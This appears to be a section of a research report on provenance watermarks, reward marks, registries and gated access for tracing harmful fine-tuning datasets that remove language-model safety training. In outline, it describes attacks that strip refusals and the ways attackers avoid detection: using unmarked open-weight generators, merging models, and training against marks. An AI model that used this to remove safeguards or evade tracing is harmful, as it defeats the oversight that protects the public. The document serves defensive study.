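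Better tests could narrow the gap. In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary language model to rewrite public datasets with a watermark, then fine-tuned three small models on the results. They looked for the mark in 100,000 tokens of the models' answers, scoring only the 40,000 where the next token was hardest to predict, because a watermark has most influence there. For a Llama model trained on medical questions, the probability of getting the result by chance was $2 \times 10^{-172}$. For a Phi model trained on the same data, it was 0.05, which is very weak evidence. The test scores few tokens and needs only a model's answers, but some of the training sets were large (Alpaca has 52,000 examples in full), so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would work with 340 examples.

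A watermark is much easier to find in the dataset itself than in the finished model, which may be all an investigator has. In Sander and colleagues' tests on 400-token answers, the typical result for a single marked answer would occur by chance about once in 63,000 tries. A company that sells fine-tuning has the whole dataset, so it could detect marked text in a few hundred answers before training starts.

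### Marks carried by scores alone

Someone can also retrain a target without giving it any text from another model, as OpenAI did when it removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding compliance. A text watermark is useless in this case. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a mark in the rewards instead.

In their experiments, a student model answered coding and mathematics questions, and a second model scored each answer from 0 to 100. The scoring model secretly favoured certain harmless habits, such as using double quotation marks in code instead of single ones. For an answer with an ordinary score $r_0$ of at least 60, the student received:

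$$r = r_0 + 5c\phi$$

The variable $\phi$ is 1 if the answer shows one habit and −1 if it shows the alternative. The variable $c$ is 1 or −1 depending on which habit the secret code favours. An answer worth 80 points gets 85 with the favoured habit and 75 with the alternative. The adjusted score can't go below 0 or above 100.

The students in the detection test trained on 10,000 to 12,473 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, which gave 160,000 to 200,000 scored answers. The researchers compared each student's habits on new questions with those of 100 similar models trained without the secret code. All eight marked students showed the favoured habits more strongly than every comparison model. None of another 40 models from other model families crossed the detection threshold.

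This is good evidence that scores alone can leave a trace, but the test is expensive because it requires training the 100 comparison models. Further training that rewarded the opposite habits also mostly removed the mark, reducing its effect from about 15 percentage points to 1.8. The experiment again used far more data than an attack needs, since Russinovich and colleagues removed safety training with a single harmful prompt. An attacker who runs their own scoring model also wouldn't put a mark in the scores.

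### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to make sure generated text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

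The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although the Code acknowledges that detection is less reliable for such text than for very long passages. The harmful pairs in the GPT-4 dataset averaged about 260 tokens including the request, so some similar answers would be too short to require a watermark.

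Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks, though they can let only verified experts, such as regulators and researchers, use the text detectors. By February 2, 2027, they must make their detectors work together. That could eventually let a company that sells fine-tuning check an uploaded dataset for other companies' marks as well as its own.

The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the part of the Code on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the leading open-weight models, were not on the list in September 2026. They must still follow Article 50 if they offer AI systems in the EU.

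### The Claude watermark

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026. It is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, in which candidate tokens compete in several rounds and a key determines which one wins. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide and has extended it to many models released before the law took effect.

Anthropic says that short passages contain too few word choices for reliable detection, and that factual text and code carry a weaker mark because often only one word is right. Light editing probably leaves some of the mark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that some older models may not reliably mark their text if a customer changes certain settings for how the model picks words. Anthropic offers detection only to selected organisations.

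Even a clear detection shows only that Claude probably processed the text, not that Claude came up with the ideas in it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could carry the mark after Claude tidied or translated it. The mark also contains no information about the customer, so investigators who found it in a harmful dataset would need Anthropic's account records to find out who had used Claude.

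### What the Code asks of open-weight developers

The Code encourages but does not require developers who supply only a model, for example by publishing its weights, to build marking into it. Article 50 covers AI systems, such as chatbots, but general-purpose models themselves fall outside it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another law firm, William Fry, says that an open-source licence doesn't exempt a system.

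An early draft of the Code suggested that open-weight models should have marks encoded in their weights during training, as JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports. The final Code encourages model-level watermarking but doesn't require it. It does require signatories to forbid users from removing metadata marks, which are labels attached to files, though for open-source models, advice in the documentation is enough. Plain text has no metadata, so this rule wouldn't help trace a harmful dataset of requests and answers.

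### The generator's user controls the mark

Anthropic's and Meta's watermarks come from the software that picks each token, not from the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model chooses that software, so they can produce unmarked text without defeating the watermark or even knowing that it exists.

Watermarks are most common in the output of the models least likely to write harmful data. Claude refuses most harmful requests and marks what it writes, while an uncensored Llama model on someone's laptop complies and marks nothing. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a dataset is safe or that a person wrote it. Extending Article 50 to every open-weight developer wouldn't add marks to the output of models that people have already downloaded, and it wouldn't bind an anonymous hobbyist who publishes an uncensored version.

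Watermarks are more useful for tracing skill that one model learned from another. If someone repeated Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiment with a current Claude model, the harmless answers used for training would carry a watermark, though it may be weaker in technical answers. The companies accused in the distillation disputes allegedly collected millions of exchanges, easily enough for a radioactivity test. Such a test could give outsiders better evidence than the accusers' account records.

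A permissive model that a company hosts, like the generator in *Shadow Alignment*, is another exception. A similar service in the EU would now have to mark the text it generates.

### Marks built into the weights

A developer can train a model to produce watermarked text, so the mark appears whatever software runs the model. This is the most direct answer to the problem, and many researchers are working on it. However, people constantly modify open-weight models, and the watermark may not survive those changes.

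*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) compares how well three such marks last through 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text. The table gives the share of marked texts that a detector still recognised when it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones:

| Mark | OLMoE model | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| WoE | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| GaussMark | 38.5% | 37.2% |
| KGW | 17.2% | 18.6% |

Even a weak mark can help an investigator, because a dataset contains many texts. If a generator with the weakest mark in the table wrote 340 answers as long as those in the test, the detector would flag about 58 of them, compared with three or four in an unmarked dataset of the same size. Removing refusals can also take far fewer than 1,000 steps, so someone who uncensors a model without thinking about watermarks might leave most of the mark intact.

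Other changes can remove a mark by accident. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that merging a marked model with others can do this, and proposes a way to train marks to withstand it. People who share uncensored models often merge them with others. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that after a model is fine-tuned on instructions, its mark can stay strong in general text but fade in answers to instructions, which are what harmful datasets consist of.

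A determined attacker is a bigger problem, since they can train against the mark or choose an older model that never had one, such as the Llama 2 70B used against GPT-4. Marks in weights would therefore mostly catch people who use a new model and don't try to hide it. That may still be a fair number, because many producers of uncensored models publish only one and rely on a free tool.

### Marks in published research datasets

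Researchers who publish harmful datasets can mark them, even if the model that generated the data left no mark. For example, they can have another model rewrite the answers with a watermark, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did with ordinary datasets. That team used a safety-trained Llama, which might refuse to rewrite harmful answers, so researchers would probably need a more permissive model.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark documents with invisible characters while leaving the visible words unchanged. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply, and a model trained on marked documents learns to produce the reply after the cue. An investigator gives a suspect model the cue and checks its output for the invisible reply. The investigator also tries cues from marks that were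 never published, and claims a match only if the real mark does better than nearly all of these. If $K$ marks are tested, including the real one, and the real one must rank in the top $k$, the chance of a false accusation is at most $k/K$. With 100 marks and a requirement to rank first, the limit is 1%.

The method detected 96.7% of cases with no false alarms when only 40 documents, or 4% of the training data, carried the mark. Forty documents is much closer to the scale of a harmful fine-tuning attack than TextSeal's 2,352 reasoning traces. The documents were blog posts, poems and news articles, typically a few hundred words long or more, so detection might need more marked examples if they were short harmful answers. The tests covered only models with about seven billion parameters.

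The marks lasted through six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, so they could help a developer detect that a harmful dataset had accidentally got into a model. But the researchers assume that nobody deliberately tries to remove the marks. The best-known harmful datasets have also been public for years, and marking a new edition leaves the old copies unmarked.

### Registries and gated access

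A mark is useful only if someone can connect it to a dataset. In Li, Eichler and colleagues' scheme, a trusted organisation issues and records each mark, so no two datasets share one. A wider registry could list harmful datasets with their marks, digital fingerprints and generators. Companies that sell fine-tuning could check uploads against it, and developers could check public data before training. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it blocked the dataset used in the GPT-4 attack.

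A registry can only recognise data that someone has registered, so it would miss a new harmful dataset, which a permissive model can easily write. A detailed public registry might also help attackers find effective data, so publishing fingerprints of the data would be safer than publishing links to it.

Marks could work well with gated access, which requires people to identify themselves, accept conditions or get approval before they can download a dataset. If each approved researcher received a copy with a different mark, the mark in a leaked copy would identify the researcher who had received it. The invisible-character method has more than $10^{24}$ possible marks, enough for every copy to have its own. But the copy might have been stolen from that researcher, and a mark can't show who trained on the data after the leak.

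The case for restricting access to the data depends on how hard it is to replace. Restricting access would hardly slow someone who only wants to remove refusals, but it would add work for safety researchers. Expert material on dangerous science, such as the biology data used in *Deep Ignorance*, is much harder to replace, so restricting it could hinder an attacker.

### Tracing after the fact and preventing harm

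A watermark doesn't stop a model from learning from watermarked text. By the time an investigator finds traces of the watermark in a model, people may have used the model for months and copied its weights to other sites, where takedowns often fail. Tracing can still help identify a source, close an account or support a legal case. The risk of being traced may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous user with a generator that doesn't watermark its output.

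Marks can prevent harm only if someone checks the data before training. This check is easy for a careful developer to add, and it could reveal that a supposedly human-written dataset came from a chatbot. But machine-written text isn't necessarily harmful, and developers train on it all the time. A filter that rejected every marked example would throw away a lot of good data while letting through an uncensored model's unmarked answers.

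A provenance mark in a finished model doesn't prove that the marked text removed the model's safeguards. If someone mixed thousands of harmless Claude answers with a few hundred harmful ones from an uncensored model, the trained model could carry only Claude's mark. Investigators could correctly conclude that the model had trained on Claude's text, but they would be wrong to blame Claude for the lost safeguards.
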